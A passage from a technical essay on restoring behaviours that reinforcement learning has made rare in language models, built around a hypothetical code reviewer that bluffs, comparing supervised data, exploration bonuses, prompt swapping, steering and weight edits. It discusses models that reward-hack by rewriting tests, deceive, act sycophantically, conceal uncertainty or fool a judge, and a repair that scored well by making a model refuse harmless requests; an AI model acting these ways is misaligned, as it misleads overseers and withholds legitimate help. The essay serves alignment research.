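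Wang and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes persistent exploration, in which every action keeps appearing in a fixed share of the training data. Q-learning can learn from an admission that the model would never produce, but another source must keep supplying it. They tested single-layer transformers, mainly on a network of 100 points, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for Q-learning as a practical repair for a large model.

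### A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning

In 2023, Razin and colleagues compared several remedies for small gradients. Their main test trained T5-base on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, where many inputs had low and nearly constant rewards. Reinforcement learning with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised finetuning came first.

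None of the usual adjustments improved the training reward. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered it to at most 0.05. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, gave at most 0.08, as did adding an entropy bonus. Razin and colleagues had expected these failures. A higher learning rate enlarges every input's gradient, so inputs with small gradients still have little influence. Higher temperatures and entropy bonuses spread probability over a huge number of possible outputs, most of which are no better.

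The supervised phase could be short. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1 per cent of the labelled inputs for 40 per cent of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full SFT. The shorter phase also left far fewer inputs whose sampled outputs all received nearly the same reward, as one would expect if it helped mainly by giving reinforcement learning outputs with different rewards to compare.

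T5-base often didn't attempt the task at all, so the failed settings are weak evidence about exploration in modern models. The supervised result has a simpler explanation, which should also hold for modern models because the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour with a small p.

But Razin and colleagues ran SFT before reinforcement learning, and Yan and colleagues used demonstrations before it or from its first step, so neither experiment tested whether supervised data can rescue a run that has already stalled. A direct test could take one of Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, correct its reward, and continue two copies with reinforcement learning, giving only one of them a few dozen supervised updates first. If only that copy recovered, the shortage of samples would be the likely cause of the other's failure. The supervised phase should be short because Liu and colleagues found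 that heavy SFT can itself make a model harder to train.

### Automated repairs of ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models. One fault was answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty, which is almost exactly the code reviewer's fault. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use examples written by the agent or by a larger model.

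Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56 per cent mainly used SFT and 28 per cent used preference optimisation. Few used on-policy reinforcement learning, largely because of the time limit. The push from preference optimisation is also not scaled by the factor p. With direct preference optimisation, its most common form, the initial push on the admission's logit in the two-behaviour model is β/2 however rare the admission is, where β is a fixed setting.

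For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Another experiment trained the model GLM-4-32B against ten faults at once, from a partly different list, and scored it in simulated conversations. On concealing uncertainty, one of those faults, the best accepted version closed 42.5 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

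Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone was not always enough. In a follow-up on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken views, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could use. With plain SFT, the agents closed at most 6.0 per cent of the gap, despite trying at least 150 methods. The maximum rose to 18.7 per cent when they could add a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen copy, and to 26.4 per cent without the restrictions. Each condition was run only once, on the same 2-billion-parameter model, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

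The low score for SFT also obscures a large difference between benchmarks. Plain SFT closed about 40 per cent of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback, but less than 2 per cent on one about personal disputes. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is small if any one of them barely improves.

This study does not show that SFT can reverse lock-in. About three quarters of the methods drew on the target model's own outputs, so those models could evidently still give useful answers in some circumstances. In one method against deception, the agent asked a model a neutral question, recorded its answer, and trained it to give the same answer when the user pressed for a false one. The method uses behaviour that is common under one prompt as off-policy data for another. This method would work for the code reviewer only if some prompt still produced honest admissions.

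### Who can supply the examples

Trainers must be able to produce a good answer to use SFT, but only to recognise one to use reinforcement learning. The difference is small for the code reviewer, because anyone who knows that no available test can settle the question can write "I can't check this". For a long proof or a subtle research judgement, the trainers may be unable to recognise or produce a good answer.

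Mistaken examples are especially harmful because SFT trains the model on them as strongly as on correct ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research contains many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that humans and AI systems may both miss systematic errors in them. Developers would then be confident in a correction that had failed. If labellers wrongly believed that a weak test settled whether a function was correct, their examples would teach the reviewer to bluff on the programs where the labellers were mistaken. Adding more examples or improving the learning algorithm would not fix that.

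Trainers can take answers from an older checkpoint or another model instead of writing them. They still have to pick out the honest admissions, and a source with the same blind spot as the reviewer won't produce any. If trainers write the examples by hand, they can only write admissions for situations they have thought of.

### Learning the words without the distinction

The reviewer should admit ignorance when it can't check a function and give a verdict when it can. If every example ends in an admission, SFT can reach a low loss by teaching the reviewer to say "I can't check this" every time. Wang and colleagues prove that, in their path-finding task, SFT teaches a model whose next step depends only on its current position and target to choose each step as often as the examples do. Similarly, a reviewer that attended only to the question's wording would admit ignorance as often as the examples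 did, whatever the program.

Chen and colleagues found that training against a narrow measure can produce a similarly narrow repair. In one run, the agents tried to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in its input, and only one benchmark counted towards their score. The best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other. Making the model too cautious was another easy way to score well. In the run with GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version closed 74 per cent of the gap for concealing uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it also refused harmless requests more often.

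Matched pairs are a partial answer, and 55 per cent of the agents' methods used them. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the feature that should decide the response. In the method against deception, the two prompts were worded identically except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. For the code reviewer, the trainers could show the same function once with a test that settles the question and once without. If the model still represents the distinction internally, as Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed Datalog models did, such pairs should help training connect it to the answer. The model's motive may or may not change as well.

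### Whether later training undoes the repair

Supervised examples change the policy but not the reward. Suppose SFT raises the probability of an admission to 90 per cent, but the grader still gives a bluff a reward of 1 and an admission 0. Further reinforcement learning would then push admissions below 1 per cent in about 600 updates, according to the two-behaviour formula with a step size of 0.1. The cause would be the reward, with little contribution from narrowed sampling.

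When two answers earn equal rewards, the more common one tends to become even more common, as in Geodesic's analysis, so the result depends on how far SFT goes. If SFT stops when 10 per cent of answers are admissions and most of the rest are bluffs, later training will widen the bluff's lead, but the same effect favours admissions if SFT continues until they outnumber bluffs.

A corrected reward gives better protection, but the repair can still weaken if later training never includes the relevant prompts. The effect of rewarding "correct" on programs with good tests can spread to programs without them, as it did between correct and buggy programs in Bottman and Oblomkov's code task. If admissions became rare again, they could be too rare for reinforcement learning to restore them when training returned to the old prompts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs last through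 extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Including some uncheckable programs in every later training run would let the trainers notice a decline while admissions are still common enough for reinforcement learning to reverse it.

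## Can wider exploration or different prompts find the missing behaviour?

When nobody can write good examples, trainers can try to make the model produce the missing behaviour itself. Some methods, such as raising the sampling temperature, use almost no information about that behaviour. A higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common, whether or not they are useful. Trainers can also change the prompt to request the behaviour directly, but only if they can describe it.

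### Raising the temperature

The sampling temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With only two behaviours, this raises the odds of the rare one to the power 1/T. If the code reviewer admits ignorance once in a million answers at a temperature of 1, the odds rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ at a temperature of 1.5, and to 10⁻³ at 2. The table applies this to the training run considered earlier, with 256 prompts per step, groups of eight, a step size of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1.

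| Temperature | Probability of an admission | Mixed groups per 1,000 steps | Expected-gradient updates until both behaviours are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 5 million |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 110,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The last column assumes that training follows the gradient of the policy at the raised temperature. The escape time is then about T²/(2ηpΔ), where p is the raised probability. If the trainers instead reweighted the samples to match the policy at temperature 1, the original one-in-a-million factor would return, as it does with importance-weighted outside data.

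Razin and colleagues found that raising the temperature didn't help, although on these figures a temperature of 2 would mostly solve the problem. This is probably because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Suppose that 1,000 nonsensical tokens each have a probability of one in a million at each step. A 100-token answer avoids all of them about 90 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, each becomes nearly 100 times as likely, just as the admission does. The chance of choosing one of them is then about 9 per cent at each step, and fewer than one answer in 10,000 avoids them all.

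Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. A cutoff like this would remove the nonsense, but it could also make the admission impossible.

A higher temperature doesn't reliably stop outputs from narrowing either. When two good answers earn the same reward, it brings their probabilities closer together but leaves the same one more likely, so training still favours that answer. The model can also cancel a fixed temperature by learning larger logits. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) used GRPO to train a toy policy with 50 actions, which started out equally likely and whose advantages formed three separate peaks. The policy ended up concentrated on one action, even though they sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Their own method, which trains the policy to match the distribution of advantages, kept all three peaks. Because they compared training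 objectives rather than temperatures, the experiment doesn't show whether the higher temperature delayed the collapse.

### Entropy terms and looser clipping

An entropy term adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient α, to the average reward. In the two-behaviour model, the push on the admission's logit becomes

p(1 − p)[Δ + α ln((1 − p)/p)].

The logarithm grows only slowly as the admission becomes rarer. At p = 10⁻⁶ it is about 13.8, so with α = 0.01 and a reward gap of 1, the entropy term strengthens the push by about 14 per cent. This reduces the escape time from 5 million updates to about 4.4 million. The factor p remains because making a one-in-a-million behaviour slightly more common barely changes the entropy.

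The same entropy term is much better at preserving a behaviour that is still fairly common. If admissions and bluffs earn the same reward, it pulls them back towards equal probability. If bluffs earn 0.1 more, it balances the reward difference once the odds of an admission fall to e^(−0.1/0.01), or about 1 in 22,000. Without the term, those odds would keep falling.

Clipping also affects variety, by limiting how much each batch can reinforce unlikely tokens. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, and it stops reinforcing a sampled token once that token's probability has risen by a set fraction, typically 20 per cent. A token that starts at 1 per cent reaches this limit at 1.2 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent can never reach it. Hao and colleagues found that most clipping events in the first ten training steps involved unlikely tokens.

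Asymmetric clipping, or clip-higher, raises only the upper clipping limit, which lets rewarded but unlikely tokens gain more probability from each batch. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, this slowed entropy collapse and sometimes reversed it. Loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse, because it let training suppress unlikely tokens further.

The main obstacle to restoring a very rare admission is the long wait for the policy to sample one, which clipping does not affect. If every batch contained an admission and raised its probability by 20 per cent, the upper clipping limit, an admission that started at one in a million would reach 10 per cent after about 63 batches. With a limit of 30 per cent, it would take about 44.

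Neither an entropy term nor clip-higher improved accuracy much in Hao and colleagues' main comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO alone averaged 44.2 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 44.5 with the entropy term and 44.7 with clip-higher. Each figure averages two training runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

Some other methods give larger advantages to tokens chosen where entropy is high. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up entropy collapse once it has begun, because updates at those points change entropy more in either direction.

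The paper's method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and reduces the weight of the updates with the largest estimated changes, to as little as 70 per cent of full weight. It averaged 48.6 per cent on the same benchmarks. But STEER limits large increases in entropy as well as large decreases, so it could slightly weaken the first updates that reward a rare admission.

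### Rewarding novelty

A novelty bonus gives extra reward to answers that differ from the others. Measuring this difference is hard, because two bluffs can make the same claim in entirely different words. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare answers by the model's hidden states, the vectors of activations that it computes at each token. They average an answer's last-layer hidden states over all its tokens and compress the result to 512 numbers, written as a vector h. For a group of k answers they form the matrix

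M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₖhₖᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive constant. Answer i then receives a bonus proportional to

hᵢᵀ M⁻¹ hᵢ.

The matrix records which directions the group's answers already cover, so an answer gets a large bonus if few others point the same way.

Suppose a group contains seven bluffs with identical vectors and one admission whose vector is at right angles to theirs. If every vector has length 1 and λ is 1, each bluff has a novelty of 1/8 and the admission has a novelty of 1/2. The bonus adds to the admission's existing reward advantage, so the update is larger. If all eight answers are identical bluffs, each has a novelty of 1/9, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change.

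The bonus is most useful when all eight answers are bluffs of different kinds. The model learns nothing from such a group under ordinary GRPO, but the bonus still favours the more unusual bluffs. Training can then keep shifting the model towards different answers before any succeeds, although nothing directs it towards an admission.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested their measure without any training. They sampled a large pool of answers to each problem, chose a varied subset and counted how many answers a checker had to grade before finding a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, choosing for novelty improved the checker's efficiency by more than 50 per cent on four mathematics and programming tasks. This reduces the grading but not the computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool.

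In training, they added the bonus to GRPO's reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics benchmark, this model solved as many problems with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. Across three benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's score at 256. GRPO models usually score lower than the starting model when both get many attempts, but this model did not. Its answers to MATH problems were less likely under the starting model than GRPO's were, which suggests that training had moved beyond the solutions the starting model was most likely to produce.

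These gains depend on informative hidden states. Without training, the weakest models gained nothing from choosing novel answers, and some did worse than with random choice. If reinforcement learning had degraded the code reviewer's representations, as it did in the Atari agents that could barely tell situations apart, an admission and a bluff might receive almost the same bonus. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe results give some reason for optimism, since their collapsed models still represented the relevant distinction. But the probe was trained to find that distinction, whereas the bonus also responds to differences in length, wording and topic.

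Choosing for novelty no longer helped when Tuyls and colleagues sampled their pool of answers at a high temperature, 1.5. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the hidden states without being more likely to be correct.

A reward bonus changes which answers training reinforces, but only after the model has produced them. Tuyls and colleagues also tried adding a novelty term to the logits during generation, which can make the model produce rare answers. On 200 hard mathematics problems, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few answers were sampled, but more once the number exceeded roughly 512 to 640 per problem. It required at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

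### Giving more weight to rare successes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. A risk-seeking objective gives more weight to the best outcomes, so a rare success counts for more. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use

(1/β) ln E[e^(βr)],

where r is the reward and β controls how strongly the objective favours high rewards. As β approaches zero, this becomes the average reward, and as β grows, it approaches the highest reward among the policy's possible outputs. In their algorithm, RS-GRPO, a rollout's advantage is

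(1/β) [e^(βr) / (the group's average of e^(βr)) − 1].

If expectations are computed exactly, this could greatly help a rare admission. If p is one in a million and admissions get a reward 1 higher than bluffs, a β of 8 multiplies the push toward admitting by about 370 and cuts the escape time from 5 million updates to about 14,000.

Small groups remove most of this benefit. In a group with one admission and seven bluffs, the admission's advantage is about 1.55 when β is 2, compared with 0.875 in GRPO without division by the spread of rewards. When β is 8, it falls to 0.87. The algorithm divides by a group average that the admission's own reward dominates, so the advantage in a group of eight can't reflect how rare admissions are. RS-GRPO also has nothing to reinforce in a group that contains only bluffs.

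Jiang and colleagues tested the objective on a policy with 100 actions, initially concentrated around an action worth 0.6, when the best action was worth 1. Ordinary policy gradient stayed at 0.6, but runs with β at 4 or more reached the best action. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the best action, so its failure here is at most practical lock-in. But the result shows that changing the objective can help a policy find the best action considerably sooner.

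The improvements on mathematics were smaller. With one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, RS-GRPO raised average pass@1 from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent and pass@32 from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent relative to GRPO. Two methods that optimise pass@k more directly reached 49.8 and 51.0 per cent at 32 attempts, but neither improved pass@1. With two other models, RS-GRPO did better than GRPO but didn't overtake the starting model at large k. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one in those cases. A collapsed code reviewer might also start too far from the best policy.

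### Rewarding varied sets of answers

A model can also learn from the value of several answers taken together. In Poly-EPO, Orney and colleagues sample a group of answers to each prompt, divide it into overlapping sets, and score each set as

(average reward) × (number of different strategies ÷ number of answers).

Another language model judges which answers use the same strategy. Each answer's advantage depends on how well the sets containing it score compared with the average set.

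Poly-EPO's formula multiplies reward by variety, so a set of answers that all earn zero scores zero, however varied it is. If bluffs earn nothing and the reviewer produces only bluffs, Poly-EPO provides no learning signal. Adding a novelty bonus to the reward, rather than multiplying the two, can still provide one. Poly-EPO is better suited to preserving variety once the model sometimes succeeds.

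It can also reinforce a mistake because it is different. Suppose a group contains seven admissions that use the same strategy and earn a reward of 1, and one bluff that uses another strategy and earns 0. A set of four that includes the bluff scores 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375, while a set of four admissions scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. The bluff therefore gets an advantage of about +0.06, and each admission gets about −0.01. This can be useful in mathematics, where an unsuccessful new approach may work later. When training a disposition, it could preserve the habit that the trainers want to remove.

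Orney and colleagues compared Poly-EPO on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that adds a novelty bonus based on the same judge. By 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model outperformed both versions of GRPO, while Poly-EPO's results kept improving with more attempts. On two artificial tasks with unlimited correct solutions, GRPO quickly settled on one successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. The starting model could evidently reach those strategies by sampling, so the result doesn't show that Poly-EPO can recover a strategy that has almost disappeared.

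### Changing the prompt

If trainers can describe the missing behaviour, they can prompt the model to produce it often without changing any weights. They might tell the code reviewer, "If the available tests cannot settle this, say so." They can sample answers under this instruction and then train the model to give the same answers without it.

The escape time depends heavily on how training treats the instructed answers. Suppose half the answers are admissions with the instruction, but only one in a million without it. Exact importance weights would restore the original escape time of 5 million updates, as they do with other outside data. If training instead treats the instructed answers as though the ordinary prompt had produced them, the two behaviours become equally likely after about 280 updates, provided the instructed answers remain evenly split.

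An instruction also fails if it makes every answer in a group an admission, because the rewards are then equal and give GRPO no learning signal. Trainers can avoid this by mixing instructed and ordinary rollouts in the same group, so that GRPO compares admissions with bluffs.

The most detailed test of this idea comes from robotics. In prompt-driven exploration, Jiang and colleagues at MIT use a second model to watch a robot's failed attempts and rewrite its instructions. In the microwave task, the robot kept grasping a nearby mug, apparently because it had learned a similar task in which it put a mug in the microwave. Its first successes came with an instruction to push the door.

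The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the original task, so a useful prompt can be ungrammatical or describe the task inaccurately. But the robot must eventually succeed with the ordinary instruction, which is what it will receive in use. Jiang and colleagues therefore move training gradually back to that instruction as success under it rises. They also average the log-probabilities of each action under the two prompts, so that one rollout trains the robot on both. In the two-behaviour model, if half of the instructed answers are admissions, this averaging replaces the factor p with a factor proportional to √p. Escape would then take about 57,000 updates, much less than with exact importance weights but far more than with no weights.

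The table gives success rates for three tasks in which the robot had no observed successes with ordinary exploration before training. Action noise is the ordinary random sampling of actions, while parameter noise randomly changes the policy's weights at the start of each attempt.

| Method | Task A, start and after 120 steps | Task B, start and after 120 steps | Task C, start and after 120 steps |
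|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 0% → 93.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Parameter noise | 0% → 0% | 33.3% → 0% | 47.1% → 0% |
| Prompt-driven exploration | 24.4% → 100% | 4.3% → 77.7% | 0% → 81.8% |

Changing the prompts can overcome a shortage of successful samples, as it did on task B. The new prompts produced occasional successes, and training made them common, while action noise had still produced none after 120 steps. On task C, the new prompts produced no observed successes at the start or after 30 steps. Learning may have transferred from other tasks, or the robot may have succeeded by chance later.

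Parameter noise produced many early successes on tasks B and C, but its success rate had fallen to zero by step 120. Finding the right behaviour is therefore not enough if training doesn't reliably transfer it to the policy that matters.

Varied wording alone wasn't enough either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their selected prompts with random paraphrases, the robots did about as well as they did with action noise. The benefit came from using the observed failures to find better instructions. The method can't produce movements the robot has never learned.

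Results with language models were much weaker. On programming problems, prompt-driven exploration sped up learning at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning gave better final results. On 30 competition mathematics problems, used for both training and testing, the new prompts gave a modest early lead and no advantage at the end. Rewording a hard mathematics problem may add little to what the model can already do, but telling the code reviewer to admit uncertainty might greatly change how often it does.

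Recontextualization, proposed in 2025 for models that exploit flaws in their graders, uses prompt swapping to change a disposition. It samples answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, then trains the model to give those answers under a prompt that permits it. Chen and colleagues used a similar swap to correct deception. Both methods work only if some prompt still produces the good behaviour.

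Trainers can check this with little effort by sampling the code reviewer under several instructions before training. They should include some programs with conclusive tests, to rule out prompts that make the reviewer admit ignorance every time.

### When exploration finds something else

Most tests of these methods use mathematics, programming or robotics, where an automatic check can reject failed attempts. Many report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can be high even when most attempts fail. A code reviewer that admitted ignorance in 1 per cent of its answers would do so at least once in 256 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, but would still bluff in nearly every answer. The better measure of a restored disposition is how often the model shows it in a single answer to an ordinary prompt.

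Exploration can also uncover reward hacks, answers that score well by exploiting the grader. In the two-behaviour model, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of a hack from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 per cent, the same increase as for an equally rare useful answer. If the hack receives more reward than the useful answer, further training will favour the hack. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without encouraging reward hacking when no automatic check is available. Orney and colleagues warn that a model might also learn to fool the judge that decides whether its strategies differ.

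Risk-seeking objectives can also favour the wrong behaviour when the grader makes random mistakes. Suppose an admission always earns 0.6, while a bluff earns 1 by mistake a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The admission has a much higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.2. With β at 4, the risk-seeking objective still values the bluff slightly more, at about 0.62 against 0.6. With β at 2, the setting that Jiang, Huang and colleagues recommend, the bluff's value falls to about 0.41, well below the admission's.

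## Can edits to the model's internals bypass sampling?

Trainers with access to a model's activations and weights have further options. They can add a direction to the activations while the model generates rollouts, so that it produces the missing behaviour and reward can reinforce it. They can also change the weights directly, without sampling. Before the unwanted habit forms, they can confine the updates that would teach it to a part of the model that they later delete.

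### How steering changes the odds

Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's hidden state h at one layer:

h → h + αv.

If the rest of the network were linear, this would add a constant c to the rare behaviour's logit relative to the common one's, multiplying the rare behaviour's odds by eᶜ. When the code reviewer admits ignorance once in a million answers, the admission's logit is 13.8 below the bluff's.

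| Constant added to the logit gap | Probability of an admission | Mixed groups per step (256 prompts, 8 rollouts each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 4.6 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 20 |
| 11.6 | 0.1 | 146 |
| 13.8 | 0.5 | 254 |

Unlike a higher temperature, a well-chosen steering vector mainly raises the probability of the admission. But real networks aren't linear, so c varies between prompts, and strong steering makes the text incoherent.

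Steering also affects programs that the reviewer can check. If the gap on those programs is −20, adding 13.8 produces admissions only 0.2 per cent of the time. If the gap is −13.8 on both kinds of program, half the answers on both become admissions, and the model has to learn the difference from the reward.

### Finding a direction

In the simplest method, trainers run the model on texts that show a behaviour and similar texts that don't, then subtract the average hidden state for one set from the average for the other. The model only has to read these texts, so trainers can look for an admission direction even if the model never writes an admission.

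In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which apply this method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Trainers can subtract the resulting vector to suppress the trait, or measure activations along it to monitor the trait.

An optimiser can also find the vector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) freezes the model and trains only the vector to make some completions more likely and others less likely. The training data came from 108 passages of reasoning in which a model committed to cheating.

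When trainers don't know which trait to look for, they can compare the model before and after training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this with versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved in unrelated conversations after learning to write insecure code or give bad advice in one field. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few active features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

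They then ranked the features by how much their activity had risen on 44 test prompts and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained versions.

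*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar control in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates.

Both sets of steering results concern dispositions produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Wang and colleagues also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misaligned by using reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, but their steering results come from the GPT-4o models trained with SFT. Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, a pattern that did not appear under SFT. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more when the model generates its own training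 data, as the sampling bottleneck would imply.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant character to a direction of this kind. The model's position along that direction can drift during some natural conversations even though its weights don't change, so a disposition can depend partly on the conversation. This is encouraging for steering, but the finding concerns the default character and doesn't show that steering can reverse a habit learned through reinforcement learning.

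### What must happen before steering stops

Steering doesn't change the weights, so when the trainers remove the vector, the reviewer will go back to bluffing unless training has taught the unsteered model to admit ignorance.

Exact importance weights would cancel the benefit of steering, as they would with other outside data. If the algorithm instead treats the steered rollouts as the model's ordinary outputs, and steering raises the probability of an admission to q, the expected push is q(1 − q)Δ, where Δ is the reward gap. When q is one half, the push is a quarter of the gap.

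That larger push lasts only while the steered rollouts include both admissions and bluffs. Suppose the trainers add 13.8 to the logit gap and leave the vector at that strength. The steered model admits ignorance in 50 per cent of its answers at first, and soon in 99 per cent. At that point, the unsteered model still does so only once in 10,000 answers. Steered groups now rarely contain a bluff, so learning slows. Bringing the unsteered model to even odds takes about 5 million updates, as many as without steering.

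If the trainers instead weaken the vector as the model learns, so that about half the steered answers are still admissions, the model reaches even odds after about 280 updates, the same as with instructed answers. Mixing steered and unsteered rollouts in the same group works about as quickly.

### Steering inside reinforcement learning

*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds steering to GRPO. Each problem gets eight rollouts, two without steering and two with each of three steering vectors.

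The vectors came from the training run itself. For problems with both successes and failures, correct answers were paired with incorrect ones, and their average hidden states were subtracted. The differences were then sorted into three clusters, and each cluster's average was used as a vector. The vectors were updated as training continued.

The gains from steering during training remained when steering was turned off for testing. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with steering solved 30.3 per cent of problems per attempt, compared with 25.5 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Steering the finished GRPO model without further training raised its score only to 25.8 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, steering during training raised the score from 49.0 to 50.8 per cent.

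Some of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right direction. Reversing the vectors, which should have pushed the model towards wrong answers, still raised the result to 27.9 per cent, about half the original gain. Steering also made success only slightly more common on 954 visual reasoning problems, where a frozen model solved 56.5 per cent within eight attempts with steering and 54.1 per cent without.

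The method would need changes before it could help the code reviewer. It finds directions by comparing successes with failures, and a reviewer that only bluffs produces no successes. Trainers could start from written examples instead.

Its importance weights would also have to change. Zeng and colleagues weight each token by its unsteered probability divided by its steered probability, up to a cap. The cap limits only large weights, so a token that is rare without steering but common with it still gets a tiny weight.

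The weighting does much less damage when an admission needs several moderately unlikely tokens. Suppose it needs three, and steering raises the probability of each from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Admissions then appear once in 1,000 answers instead of once in a million, and each token has a weight of 0.1, so the expected push is about 100 times as large. Solutions to mathematics problems may often have this structure, so the results may not carry over to a disposition that depends on one very unlikely choice.

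*Guided-RLVR* (2026) inserts tokens instead of vectors to steer the model's reasoning. A small controller reads the hidden state at sentence boundaries and chooses the tokens, and training updates the controller and the model together.

*From Rebound to Remedy* tested steering against a habit that reinforcement learning was producing in models, rewriting tests so that any program passes. It extracted a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of written sentences unrelated to coding, then removed the part of the hidden state that pointed towards shortcuts during rollouts. This lowered the rate of cheating at the end of training from 99.9 to 72.3 per cent in one model and from 78.9 to 53.4 per cent in another.

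Cheating therefore remained dominant. It still earned full reward whenever it appeared, and the models could learn to produce it without the blocked direction. The paper doesn't make clear whether the block stayed on during testing, so the remaining cheating may include both cheating learned under the block and cheating that returned once the block was removed.

### Changing the weights directly

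A weight edit needs no rollouts. Trainers can build αv into a layer as a bias, a constant the layer adds to its output. This is equivalent to leaving steering on for every user, so both the benefit and the side effects last.

They can also delete a direction. If a matrix W produces a layer's output and v has length 1, replacing W with

(I − vvᵀ)W

prevents that matrix from writing anything along v. Here I is the identity matrix. To remove the direction from the model, trainers have to make the same change to every matrix that writes to the hidden state.

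Deleting the probe's direction could make Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed Datalog models worse. If the models used that direction for their verdicts, deleting it would erase the distinction between derivable and underivable puzzles that the probe could still detect. Subtracting a constant from the scores could instead undo their shift. If underivable puzzles averaged +13 and derivable ones +22, subtracting 17 would put the averages on opposite sides of zero again.

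This edit would also test whether the shift caused the bluffing. The experimenter would subtract the constant and check whether the model then labelled underivable puzzles correctly while keeping its correct verdicts on derivable ones. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would serve as a control. If neither edit changed the verdicts, the probe would probably have found a feature that the model doesn't use for this decision.

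Trainers with an older checkpoint can instead undo part of the weight change since that checkpoint. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they averaged an overtrained model with its base model. Undoing part of the change may also weaken useful skills learned over the same period.

Trainers can edit a habit more precisely when it is concentrated in a small part of the weights. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning only a rank-one adapter, a very simple change to a single weight matrix. Removing that adapter would undo the training. A long reinforcement-learning run updates many matrices, so its effects may be much harder to isolate.

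Later training can reverse these edits, just as it can reverse the effects of supervised examples, if the reward still favours bluffing. A few supervised examples can often have the same effect as an edit, and the evidence for them is better. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed nearly all misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead left a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent.

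### Training a habit into a part that can be deleted

Gradient routing controls where training stores a behaviour, which makes a later weight edit easier. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze a model's original weights and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.

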